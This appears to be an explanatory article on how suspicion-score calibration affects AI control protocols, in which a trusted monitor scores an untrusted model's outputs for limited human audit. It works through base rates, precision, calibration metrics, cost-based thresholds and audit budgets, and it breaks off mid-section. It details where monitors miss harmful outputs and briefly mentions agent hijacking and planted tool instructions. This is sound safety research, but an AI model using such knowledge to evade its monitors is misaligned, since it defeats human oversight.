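# How monitor calibration affects the effectiveness of AI control protocols

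## What is a suspicion score, and what does it mean for it to be calibrated?

Monitor calibration is how closely the scores that an AI monitor gives to another model's outputs match how often those outputs turn out to be harmful. It is a topic in AI control, a branch of AI safety research on getting useful work out of a model that its developers cannot fully trust. A control protocol is a set of rules for what to monitor, check and block when using such a model. Typically, a capable model (the monitored model) does the work, while a weaker model that the developers trust more (the monitor) reads each output and gives it a suspicion score, a number for how likely the output is to be harmful. A harmful output is one that a careful reviewer would want to stop, such as code with a backdoor. People then audit a few outputs, checking them more slowly but more reliably than the monitor does.

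People cannot audit everything an AI system does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts human oversight among the standard safeguards but notes that it is often impractical, for instance in chat applications with millions of users, where decisions come too fast. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists as a research frontier the use of people together with "relatively trusted weaker systems" to monitor smarter, untrusted systems. Companies already seem to do roughly this. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) pieces together the controls of a generic frontier AI company from system cards, risk reports and similar material. It assumes automated monitors, then filtering and summarising, then a limited amount of human audit, although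 its monitors are as capable as frontier models.

Monitors can produce suspicion scores in different ways. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, ran one published monitor prompt on two language models. With one model, the score was the probability it assigned to the word "true" as its verdict, taken at the most suspicious step of a session. With the other, it was the number of steps the model had flagged. A developer can also ask a monitor for a number from 0 to 100. A protocol can compare any of these scores with a threshold, and block an output or send it for a check if the score is at or above that threshold. None of these methods guarantees that the score is the probability of misbehavior, even when it lies between 0 and 1.

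### A day of 10,000 outputs

Consider a hypothetical company whose model produces 10,000 outputs a day, 20 of them harmful, and whose staff have time to audit 100. The base rate, meaning the share of outputs that are harmful, is 0.2%, and the audit budget is 1% of outputs. At its threshold, the monitor flags 16 of the 20 harmful outputs and 100 of the 9,980 harmless ones. Four error rates describe the result.

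| Measure | Definition | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | share of harmful outputs that the monitor flags | 16 / 20 = 80% |
| Miss rate | share of harmful outputs that it does not flag | 4 / 20 = 20% |
| False positive rate | share of harmless outputs that it flags | 100 / 9,980 ≈ 1% |
| Precision | share of flagged outputs that are harmful | 16 / 116 ≈ 14% |

Harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by 499 to 1, so even with a false positive rate of 1%, six out of seven flags are false alarms, and the 116 flags exceed the audit budget. Perfect recall would barely help, because the monitor would catch all 20 harmful outputs but still raise the same 100 false alarms, a precision of one in six.

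With base rate π, recall R and false positive rate F, the general formula is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Precision depends on π, but recall and the false positive rate do not, so a monitor can look much better in a test than in use. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents (models that act through software tools and that an attacker has redirected with planted instructions). Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The researchers then tested their own detectors, one of which had a recall of 77% and a false positive rate of 19%. On their roughly balanced test set, those rates imply a precision of about 80%. When 2% of sessions are attacks, the same rates give a precision of 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and when 0.1% are attacks, the precision is 0.40%.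 In the running example, this detector would catch about 15 harmful outputs a day and raise about 1,900 false alarms.

The false positive rate depends on which harmless cases the monitor scores, even though it appears as a constant in the formula. At a 2% attack rate, Abbasi and colleagues got a precision of 0.117 when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 when all of them were deliberately difficult.

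Some benchmarks now account for the base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict misbehaviour before it happens, reports precision at a base rate of 8%, taken from malicious user queries as the closest available proxy. It calls a monitor informative if its miss rate is at most 25% and its precision is at least 70%. At a base rate of 8%, a monitor that just meets the first condition also meets the second if its false positive rate is at most 2.8%. At the running example's base rate of 0.2%, the limit is 0.064%, or about six false alarms a day, which is more than forty times as strict.

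### Calibration and discrimination

A monitor is calibrated if, for every score s that it gives,

P(harmful | score = s) = s.

If a monitor's suspicion scores are calibrated, about one in ten outputs with a score of 0.1 is harmful, as are about eight in ten with a score of 0.8. Calibration describes groups of outputs. Each output is either harmful or not, so auditing a single output cannot prove that a score of 0.1 is wrong.

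Discrimination is separate from calibration and measures how well the scores rank harmful outputs above harmless ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful output scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Random scoring has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1.

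A monitor can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for choosing which outputs to audit. If 20 in 10,000 outputs are harmful, a monitor that gives every output a score of 0.002 is perfectly calibrated. But because all the scores are the same, auditors can only pick outputs at random. With 100 audits a day, they would find 0.2 harmful outputs a day on average, or one every five days.

Suppose an inflated monitor gives each of the 20 harmful outputs a score of 0.9 and each of the 9,980 harmless ones 0.6. It ranks every harmful output above every harmless one, so auditing the 100 highest-scoring outputs finds all 20. But anyone who read its scores as probabilities would expect about 6,000 harmful outputs a day. This doesn't matter if the protocol only audits the top 100, but it does if a rule depends on the score itself. For example, a rule that blocks everything above 0.5 would block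 all 10,000 of the day's outputs.

More generally, any change to the scores that preserves their order, such as halving or squaring them all, leaves the AUROC unchanged but can ruin or repair the calibration. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, therefore treat the quality of a classifier's yes-or-no decisions, probabilities and rankings as separate properties that need separate measures. The detector that raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one had an AUROC of 0.879. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of sentiment analysis, adds a practical test of whether acting on the selected cases improves the final decisions, which neither AUROC nor calibration can establish.

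### Measuring miscalibration

Real monitors fall between these extremes. The table gives an example of a graded monitor that uses only four scores. For each score, it compares the number of harmful outputs expected if the monitor were calibrated (the score times the number of outputs given that score) with the actual number.

| Score | Outputs | Harmful outputs expected | Harmful outputs present | Observed rate |
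| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 9,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 900 | 9 | 5 | 0.006 |
| 0.10 | 80 | 8 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 16 | 8 | 0.40 |
| All | 10,000 | 42 | 20 | 0.002 |

This monitor is decent at guiding auditors. The 100 audits cover exactly the outputs with the two highest scores, and they find 12 of the 20 harmful ones. But its scores are all too high by a factor of about two or three if they are read as probabilities.

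A calibration curve plots the observed rate against the score. For a calibrated monitor, the points lie on the diagonal. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of miscalibration. Overconfident scores are too far from 0.5, underconfident scores are too close to it, and scores biased towards one class are consistently above or below the observed rate. The graded monitor's scores are biased towards "harmful", so its whole curve is below the diagonal. On a plot with axes from 0 to 1, however, the points for 9,900 of the 10,000 outputs are in the bottom left corner, almost on the diagonal.

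Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number. It sorts outputs into bins by score, takes the absolute gap between the mean score and the observed rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the outputs:

ECE = Σ (outputs in bin / all outputs) × |observed rate − mean score|.

With one bin per score, the ECE is the sum of the absolute differences between the expected and actual numbers of harmful outputs, divided by the total number of outputs. The differences are 6, 4, 4 and 8, which add up to 22, so the ECE is 22 / 10,000 = 0.0022. This is very low, but a monitor that gives every output a score of 0 has an even lower ECE of 0.002.

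The Brier score, which avoids bins, is the mean squared difference between the suspicion score and the outcome, where a harmful output counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, so lower is better. A harmful output with a suspicion score of 0.80 adds 0.04 to the sum of squared differences, and a harmless output with the same score adds 0.64. Over the day, the sum is 19.99 for the graded monitor, which gives a Brier score of about 0.0020, and 19.96 for the constant monitor. The graded monitor's Brier score is therefore very slightly worse, even though it finds 12 harmful outputs a day and the constant monitor finds one every five days.

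The reason becomes clear once one splits the score into parts. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) gives a compact derivation. Write F for the score and Y for the outcome. Conditioning on F, the Brier score equals E[Var(Y | F)] + E[(F − E[Y | F])²], and the law of total variance turns the first term into Var(Y) − Var(E[Y | F]). Hence

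Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

- Uncertainty, Var(Y), depends only on the base rate. In the example it is 0.002 × 0.998 per output, or 19.96 over the day.
- Resolution, Var(E[Y | F]), measures how far the observed rates at the different scores spread around the base rate. The constant monitor has none; the graded monitor has 3.39 over the day, nearly all of it from the 20 outputs at the top, where the observed rate is 0.40.
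- Reliability, despite its name, measures miscalibration: the squared gap between score and observed rate. The graded monitor's is 3.42, of which the same 20 outputs contribute 3.20.

The sum 19.96 − 3.39 + 3.42 equals the day's total of 19.99. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives the usual test of a useful forecast, that resolution should exceed reliability, and the graded monitor narrowly fails it. This result is a fair assessment of the monitor's scores as probabilities but a poor one of its ranking. Replacing the four scores with the observed rates (a simple form of recalibration) would reduce the reliability term to zero and the day's total to 16.57, but the 100 audits would still find the same 12 harmful outputs.

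### How a low average hides a large error

The graded monitor's ECE is about 0.2 percentage points, but its error among the 20 most suspicious outputs is 40 percentage points. Both figures are correct. Those 20 outputs are only 0.2% of the total, so even the largest possible error among them can add at most 0.2 percentage points to the ECE. The 100 outputs that people audit can add at most 1 percentage point. When the base rate is low, the ECE therefore mostly measures calibration on outputs that nobody will look at.

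The common practice of using bins of equal width makes this worse. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), for example, uses ten such bins. In the running example, the lowest bin, from 0 to 0.1, would hold at least 9,900 of the outputs. Within a bin, scores that are too high cancel out scores that are too low before the absolute value is taken.

A solar flare forecaster shows the imbalance on real data. *EVEREST* (2026) reports calibration error separately for 71,625 observation windows without a flare and 104 windows with one. The error was 0.0097 for the first group and 0.4236 for the second. Weighted by group size, the two average about 0.010, so the 104 flare windows barely affect the average. The 0.4236 needs careful interpretation, because even a well-calibrated forecaster gives many flares a probability below 1, which counts as error when flares are scored alone. *EVEREST* also notes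 that a figure from so few cases is likely to be erratic.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests using the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, for risk-averse applications, so that the average cannot hide large errors. It is 0.40 for the graded monitor, but this estimate is based on only 20 outputs, 8 of them harmful. The true rate of harmful outputs in that bin could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 20% to 60%, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6.

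Another option is to score the harmful and harmless outputs separately. Prati and Johari prove that, within a family of Brier-type measures, the only ones that don't change with the base rate are those that depend only on the mean squared error on positives and the mean squared error on negatives. On harmful outputs, the graded monitor's error is 0.57 and the constant monitor's is 0.996. The ordinary Brier score obscured this difference by averaging in 9,980 harmless outputs. However, neither error shows whether 80% of outputs scored 0.8 are harmful, since that percentage also depends on the base rate.

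These calculations also require knowing which outputs are harmful. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, note that nobody can estimate the ECE with guaranteed accuracy without further assumptions, and that the binned versions only approximate it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds that the computed value tends to fall as the sample grows, even if the model's calibration stays the same. An ECE from a small test set is therefore not directly comparable to one from a large deployment.

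### Calibrated probabilities and calibrated thresholds

Developers often call a monitor "calibrated" when they have only chosen its threshold to produce a certain false positive rate. They score harmless outputs and set the threshold so that, say, 1% of them score above it. This does not change the scores, which need not be probabilities.

In the running example, such a threshold fixes the number of false alarms at about 100 a day. It doesn't determine how many harmful outputs the monitor catches, so it doesn't determine precision, the probability that a flagged output is harmful. With a recall of 80%, precision is 14%. With a recall of 10%, the monitor catches only 2 harmful outputs a day at the same "calibrated" threshold, and precision falls to 2%.

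A threshold of this kind has one advantage over a calibrated probability, which is that its false positive rate doesn't depend on how common harmful outputs are. Suppose harmful outputs rise from 20 to 200 a day, while harmful and harmless outputs each look the same as before. The false positive rate stays at 1%. With a recall of 80%, the monitor now catches 160 harmful outputs and raises 98 false alarms. Its precision rises from 14% to 62%, and any probabilities that matched the old frequencies are now far too low.

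A fixed threshold may no longer flag the intended share of harmless outputs when the kind of harmless output changes. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set the cut-offs of a misuse detector so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in their validation data, and then kept them fixed. The detector flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions in their main test set and 5.73% of harmless requests in a cybersecurity benchmark, both close to the target. On ordinary coding sessions it flagged 0.56%, about a tenth of the rate in the main test set. This meant fewer false alarms than intended, but the error was large and came from distribution shift alone, meaning a difference between the outputs used to tune a monitor and those it now scores.

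The false positive rate can also be right overall but too high for one kind of output. *NormDetect* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text on websites, sets its threshold so that 0.1% of a pool of human-written documents score above it, and warns that such a threshold can still flag far more human writing in one section of a site. The same could easily happen to the company with 10,000 outputs. If 500 of its harmless outputs are database jobs, and the monitor flags 15% of those but only 0.25% of the rest, the overall false positive rate is still about 1%, but about three quarters of the false alarms are database jobs.

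## When does a wrong score lead to a wrong decision?

A company can derive a monitor's threshold from costs instead of from a target false positive rate. Let p be the true probability that an output is harmful, k the cost of an audit, H the harm that the output does if nobody stops it, and q the chance that an audit catches it. Without an audit, the expected cost of a harmful output slipping through is pH. With an audit, the expected cost is k + p(1 − q)H, the price of the check plus the harm that gets past it. An audit pays for itself when it lowers the expected cost, which happens when

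p > k / (qH).

Suppose an audit costs $50 in engineer time, a harmful output does $5,000 of damage, and auditors catch every harmful output they review. The threshold is then 50 / 5,000, or 1%. If auditors caught only half of the harmful outputs they reviewed, the threshold would be 2%.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of this rule from a table of four costs, one for each combination of decision and outcome. These costs affect the decision only through the threshold they determine. Medicine has used the rule for longer, and *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) traces it to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. A doctor who treats patients above a 5% risk implicitly values the benefit of a needed treatment at 19 times the harm of a needless one. The company's 1% threshold implies a ratio of 99 to 1, or $4,950 to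 $50.

A decision is wrong if someone who knew the true risk would not have made it, so a right decision can still turn out badly. For example, letting through an unchecked output with a true risk of 0.5% is correct even if that output does damage, because auditing 200 such outputs would cost $10,000 and avert $5,000 of harm on average. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a doctor who correctly judges melanoma to be the most likely diagnosis for a patient who turns out to have psoriasis.

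### The cost of acting on a wrong score

Write t* for the cost-based threshold and c(s) for the true rate at score s (the calibration curve). Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give an exact formula for the regret from miscalibration, meaning the expected loss from acting on s instead of c(s). With the audit costs above, the regret per output is

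qH × |c(s) − t*| if s and c(s) call for different decisions, and 0 otherwise.

Under this formula, an error in the score causes a loss only if it puts the score and the true rate on opposite sides of the threshold. The size of the loss then depends on how far the true rate is from the threshold, not on how far the score is from the true rate.

Wrong scores can have odd effects on decisions, as the graded monitor from the running example shows. Suppose the company audits every output that scores 0.01 or more and can buy as many audits as it likes at $50 each. If the number of audits were fixed, whether an output was audited would also depend on the other outputs' scores.

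| Score | Outputs | True rate | Decision from the score | Right decision | Loss per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 9,000 | 0.03% | pass | pass | $0 |
| 0.01 | 900 | 0.56% | audit | pass | $20,000 |
| 0.10 | 80 | 5% | audit | audit | $0 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 40% | audit | audit | $0 |

The score of 0.80 is wrong by 40 percentage points but causes no loss, because the actual rate of 40% is still far above the 1% threshold for auditing. The whole $20,000 loss comes from the score of 0.01, which is off by less than half a percentage point but leads to 900 audits that cost $45,000 and avert only $25,000 of harm.

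Suppose a monitor misstates the odds of harm, p / (1 − p), by a factor of ten. If it overstates them, a score of 0.01 corresponds to true odds of 1 to 990, so a company that uses a cutoff of 0.01 audits every output with a true risk above about 0.1%. If it understates them, the same score corresponds to true odds of 10 to 99, and the company fails to audit outputs with true risks from 1% to about 9%. The company can lose at most $45 on a single output in the first case and about $410 in the second.

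The total also depends on how many outputs fall in each range, and low-risk outputs are usually far more common. With the true rates in the table, overstating the odds tenfold wastes engineers' time on 900 needless audits and costs the company $20,000 a day. Understating them tenfold leaves the 80 outputs with a 5% risk unchecked, which lets four more harmful outputs through and costs a similar amount, $16,000.

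A developer can easily make a tenfold error by calibrating a monitor at the wrong base rate. Elkan proved how true probabilities change when only the base rate changes. In terms of odds, every output's odds change by the same factor as the base rate's odds. If a developer calibrates a monitor on a test set in which 2% of outputs are harmful and then uses it where 0.2% are, its scores overstate the odds of harm by a factor of 10.2. With a balanced test set, the factor is 499, so a cutoff of 0.01 corresponds to a true risk of 0.002%, and the company would audit all 10,000 outputs.

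A company that expects miscalibration but does not know whether scores will be too high or too low could move the threshold in advance. Rothblum and Yona propose the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret over all predictors whose calibration error is at most α. In their example, a patient has a predicted risk of 4% and the treatment threshold is 5%. Treating the patient can still make sense, because the possible benefit if the prediction is too low outweighs the possible harm if it is too high.

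If α limits the error at each score, the true rate behind a score s lies between s − α (or zero, if α exceeds s) and s + α. Passing the output risks a regret proportional to s + α − t*. On the same scale, auditing it risks t* − (s − α), or t* if the true rate could be zero. When α is smaller than t*, the two regrets are equal at s = t*, so the threshold should stay at t*. When α is larger, they are equal at s = 2t* − α. With t* at 1% and α at 1.5 percentage points, the company should audit from a score of 0.5%. With α at 2 points or more, it should audit everything.

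Auditing everything would cost $500,000 a day and avert $100,000 of harm. The advice to do so is based on a worst case in which even outputs with a score near zero have a true risk of 2%. A company that knows its base rate is 0.2% can rule this out for most of its outputs. This kind of hedging suits decisions with a threshold well above the likely calibration error, but in those cases it barely changes the threshold.

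### When only the order matters

Moving the threshold to the right score eliminates all the losses above. If the monitor overstates the odds tenfold, the company should audit at scores of 0.092 and above, instead of 0.01 and above. If it understates them tenfold, the threshold should be 0.001. More generally, if the score is g(p) for some strictly increasing function g, then p is at least t* exactly when the score is at least g(t*). Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove a version of this for real classifiers. If the calibration curve never falls, setting the threshold where the curve reaches t* eliminates the regret from miscalibration. For the graded monitor, any threshold above 0.01 and up to 0.10 saves the $20,000 a day.

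Elkan gave similar advice about naive Bayes classifiers, which are older and simpler models. These classifiers usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but tend to rank cases correctly, so he recommended finding by experiment the score that corresponds to the desired probability. A protocol that always audits the 100 highest-scoring outputs does not need this step, because a distortion that preserves the scores' order leaves the same 100 outputs at the top.

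The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) explains why the order can be enough. Let f₁(x) be the probability of output x among harmful outputs, and f₀(x) its probability among harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is Λ(x) = f₁(x) / f₀(x). Among all rules with a false positive rate of at most α, the one with the highest recall flags every output whose likelihood ratio is above a cutoff chosen to make the false positive rate exactly α. (If many outputs tie at the cutoff, the rule flags a random share of them.) Flagging x adds f₁(x) to recall and f₀(x) to the false positive rate, so the likelihood ratio is the recall gained per unit of false positives, and the best rule flags the outputs with the highest ratios first.

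Any strictly increasing function of the likelihood ratio gives the same ranking, and a cutoff that lets through a fixed share of harmless outputs moves along with the scores. The probability of harm is one such function, because Bayes' theorem gives

p / (1 − p) = π / (1 − π) × Λ,

where π is the base rate. A change in the base rate multiplies every output's odds by the same factor, so it changes neither the ranking nor the Neyman–Pearson rule.

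A change in the base rate does change the cost-based rule. At a base rate of 0.2%, an output passes the 1% threshold if its likelihood ratio is above 5.0. At a base rate of 2%, a ratio of 0.5 is enough, so the company should audit even some outputs that look more typical of harmless work than of harmful work. The lemma does not guarantee that a monitor ranks outputs by their likelihood ratio, and changing the threshold cannot correct a poor ranking.

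Calibration still has an advantage when a company uses the same scores for several decisions. If the damage from a harmful output rises from $5,000 to $50,000, the cost-based threshold falls to 0.1%, and a company with miscalibrated scores has to work out again which score corresponds to that threshold. Gopalan and Hu (2025) prove in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that treating scores as true probabilities is the best way to use them in every decision task if and only if the scores are calibrated. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also point out that moving the threshold is no easier than recalibrating, since both require estimating the calibration curve.

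### When the right threshold is not enough

Moving the threshold is only a partial fix if the calibration curve falls at any point. Suppose the graded monitor scores another 100 outputs a day at 0.90 because they quote security warnings, and only 0.2% of these are harmful. Any threshold low enough to catch the outputs at 0.10 and 0.80 also sends these 100 to the auditors, at a net loss of $4,000 a day. A protocol that audits the 100 highest-scoring outputs would do much worse, because it would use all its audits on the quoted warnings and find one harmful output every five days instead of 12 a day. Recalibrating each score separately would fix this, but only because it would change how the outputs are ranked.

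Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, consider such cases unrealistic for practical decisions because nobody carries an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. That is reasonable for weather forecasts, but less obviously so for a monitor that may react to alarming vocabulary.

The order of the probabilities is also not enough when the stakes differ between outputs. In Elkan's example, a bank approves or refuses card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%.

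Similarly, a company should compare outputs by their expected harm, pH, which is the probability of damage times its size. A distortion that preserves the order of p can still change the order of pH. Suppose that a change to a payment system has a 0.5% risk of causing $50,000 of damage, and a change to an internal report has a 4% risk of causing $1,000. The expected harms are $250 and $40, so only the payment change is worth a $50 audit. If the monitor's scores are the squares of the true probabilities, the apparent expected harms are $1.25 and $1.60, and the report change ranks first. Multiplying all the probabilities by the same constant would not change the order.

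Even perfect calibration does not make a score the true risk of each output. *Beyond calibration*, a 2022 paper on neural networks, describes confusing the two as a common mistake, and defines a calibrated score as the average true probability of all the cases that receive it. Gopalan and Hu note that one calibrated forecaster can give a day a 60% chance of rain while another gives it 30%, because they group days differently.

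Grouping loss is the loss from giving the same score to outputs with different true risks. For squared error, it is the variance of the true risk among outputs with the same score. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the idea to language models' confidence in their own answers. It estimates a lower bound on the loss by measuring how much error rates differ between subgroups with the same confidence.

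In the running example, suppose the company has recalibrated its monitor, so the 900 outputs that used to score 0.01 now score 0.0056. The protocol stops auditing them, which is the right decision if all 900 are treated alike. But suppose 100 of them change login code and contain four of the group's five harmful outputs. The true risk of these 100 is 4%, while that of the other 800 is about 0.1%. Auditing just the 100 would cost $5,000 and prevent $20,000 of harm. The company misses this gain of $15,000 a day, and it cannot recover it by changing the threshold or adjusting the score, because all 900 outputs have the same score.

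Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on this regret that require only the calibration curve, the threshold and the grouping loss. For the 900 outputs, the bounds are about $560 and $19,200 a day, a range too wide to help much in deciding whether to build a better monitor. The bounds are closer together in other settings, and the upper bound is only guaranteed to be attainable at a threshold of 50%.

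The same researchers tested their estimates on hate-speech detection, with 6 pre-trained models, 14 datasets and thresholds from 1% to 99%. They measured how much fine-tuning and similar methods improved decisions beyond the gain from recalibration. The midpoint of their two bounds explained about half of the variation in this further improvement. AUROC, the Brier score and the usual measures of calibration error each explained at most a tenth.

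### Measuring calibration by its effect on decisions

Expected calibration error (ECE) does limit the damage that miscalibration can do. Rossellini and colleagues show that, for a decision with two options, the regret cannot exceed the ECE in suitable units, which for audits means qH × ECE per output. The graded monitor's ECE of 0.0022 therefore limits the loss to $11 per output, or $110,000 a day. The actual loss is $20,000. The bound is uninformative in this case, because all 20 harmful outputs together would do only $100,000 of damage if the company audited nothing.

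*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) uses a weather forecaster to show that miscalibrated forecasts can still lead to the right decisions. On half of all days the forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain, and it rains on 20% of those days. On the other half it gives a 60% chance, and it rains on 80% of those days. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is at least 50% loses nothing, because they would make the same choices with the corrected forecasts of 20% and 80%.

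Another person might have a threshold of 30% and would lose from the same errors. Hu and Wu therefore define the calibration decision loss (CDL) as the most that anyone could gain on average by replacing the scores with the observed rates, across all decision tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

This leaves a wide range when the ECE is small, and Gopalan and Hu give examples at both ends. In one, the forecast is always 50% and the true rate is 55%. The ECE is 0.05 and the CDL is 0.10, because someone with a threshold just above 50% makes the wrong choice every time. In the other, forecasts are spread evenly over almost the whole scale and are all 5 percentage points too high. The ECE is again 0.05, but the CDL is only about 0.0025. For any threshold, only the roughly 5% of forecasts just above it lead to a wrong choice, and those choices do little harm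 because the true rates are close to the threshold.

CDL measures the right thing, but nobody can estimate it reliably from a sample if the scores vary continuously. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows why with the example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose scores are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In a finite sample, practically every score occurs only once, so with hindsight one can replace each score with its outcome, 0 or 1. The loss measured on the sample is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample is, although the true loss is zero.

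Some other measures are easy to estimate, but a good result on them does not prevent bad decisions. One is the distance to calibration, the average change in scores needed to reach the nearest calibrated predictor. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster that predicts a 50.01% chance of rain on every dry day and 49.99% on every rainy day. Moving every forecast to 50% would make it calibrated, so the distance is only 0.01 percentage points. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% would take it on every dry day and no rainy ones.

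Rossellini and colleagues propose a compromise, the cutoff calibration error. For any interval of scores, one can average the difference between outcome and score over all outputs, counting outputs outside the interval as zero. The cutoff calibration error is the largest absolute value of this average across all intervals. Errors in opposite directions can cancel within an interval, which makes the measure easier to estimate than ECE. A low value guarantees that no order-preserving adjustment of the scores would improve a decision between two options by much, but an adjustment that changes their order still might.

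*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) examines how far this compromise can go, restricting CDL to the gains available from a chosen family of adjustments. A finite sample is enough to estimate this restricted CDL for order-preserving adjustments, and for those that cross any given level only a limited number of times. It is not enough for the family of all adjustments without sudden jumps, which includes functions that rise and fall arbitrarily often.

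Bairaktari and colleagues instead change how people use the scores. If a decision-maker rounds each score to a grid, many outputs share a score and their true rate can be measured. Their measure, soft-binned CDL, limits the loss in every decision task, as long as the decision-maker acts on the rounded scores. The table compares it with other measures. In the table, T is the number of outputs whose true status is known.

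| Measure | Protection for decisions | Estimation error shrinks like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CDL | all adjustments | does not shrink |
| Smooth calibration error (closely related to distance to calibration) | none | 1/√T |
| Cutoff calibration error | order-preserving adjustments only | 1/√T |
| Binned ECE | all adjustments, with rounded scores | 1/∛T |
| Soft-binned CDL | all adjustments, with rounded scores | (log T)/√T |

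*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* proposes a rank-based measure that is also meant to be estimable from a finite sample and to protect decisions.

These guarantees are weak when harm is rare. In the running example, a company that audits nothing loses 0.2% of H per output on average, so a guarantee is only useful if it limits the loss to well below 0.002, taking H as 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error that shrinks like 1/√T reaches 0.002 after 250,000 labelled outputs, and one that shrinks like 1/∛T reaches it after 125 million. At 100 audits a day, labelling even 250,000 outputs would take almost seven years.

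A company with a single audit decision needs only a good estimate of the calibration curve around its own threshold, not protection for every possible task. In the hate-speech tests of Perez-Lebel and colleagues, the estimated regret at the threshold in use explained 88% of the variation in how much a standard recalibration method improved decisions, while ECE and similar measures predicted the improvement very poorly. Their estimates used 15 bins with equal numbers of cases, which would be too coarse for the company with 10,000 outputs. The top bin would hold 667 outputs, 2.3% of them harmful, and that rate would seem to justify auditing them all. But 567 of those outputs would come from the group with a true rate of 0.56%, which is too low to justify auditing.

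## How does miscalibration misspend an audit budget?

The cost-based rule assumes that a company can buy another audit whenever one is worth its price. With a fixed number of auditors, auditing one output means not auditing another. A badly chosen audit then wastes $50 of engineer time and also allows harm that a better-chosen audit would have prevented.

The company can spend a fixed audit budget in two basic ways. It can collect a batch of outputs, rank them by suspicion score and audit the top k, where k is the number of audits the budget allows. Or it can choose a threshold in advance and audit each output as it arrives if its score reaches the threshold.

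### Ranking a batch or filtering a stream

A distortion that preserves the order of the scores leaves the top k unchanged, but it can change how many outputs a fixed threshold flags. At a threshold of 0.10, the graded monitor flags exactly the 100 outputs that the company can audit, 12 of them harmful. If an update to the monitor raises every score of 0.01 to 0.10 and every 0.10 to 0.50, the same threshold flags 1,000 outputs, ten times the budget. If the update instead lowers every 0.10 to 0.05, the threshold flags only 20 outputs, so auditors find 8 harmful ones and leave 80 audits unused.

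Ranking also copes better when the number of auditors is uncertain. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *A new perspective on classification*, study this problem for teams such as credit card fraud investigators, who can look at only a few transactions a day. Let w₁ be the chance that the team has time for at least one case, w₂ the chance that it has time for at least two, and so on, so that the w's never increase. Let r₁ and r₂ be the expected gains from investigating two cases, with r₁ ≥ r₂. Putting the more valuable case first beats the reverse order by

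(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) − (w₁r₂ + w₂r₁) = (w₁ − w₂)(r₁ − r₂) ≥ 0.

The same swap works for any pair, so the best plan is to audit in descending order of expected gain, whatever the distribution of capacity. If two auditors are ill, the others follow the same order and stop earlier. However, the proof takes the predicted gains as given, so the plan may not be best if prediction errors change the order.

The main drawback of ranking is that some harmful outputs may have been running for hours by the time a company has ranked the day's outputs. Smaller batches reduce the delay and catch almost as many harmful outputs. If outputs arrive at random times and auditors check the four highest-scoring ones every hour, they find about 11 harmful outputs a day instead of 12. Ranking can also hide a change in risk, because the number of audits stays the same however many outputs are harmful. With a fixed threshold,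 the company can at least see from a sudden jump in flags that something has changed, although it could be either the outputs or the scores.

Thresholds can miss their target even without an update. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 largely synthetic transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In others, a tool returns text with a planted malicious instruction. The monitors give scores from 1 to 10 as a transcript unfolds and flag it if any score reaches the threshold.

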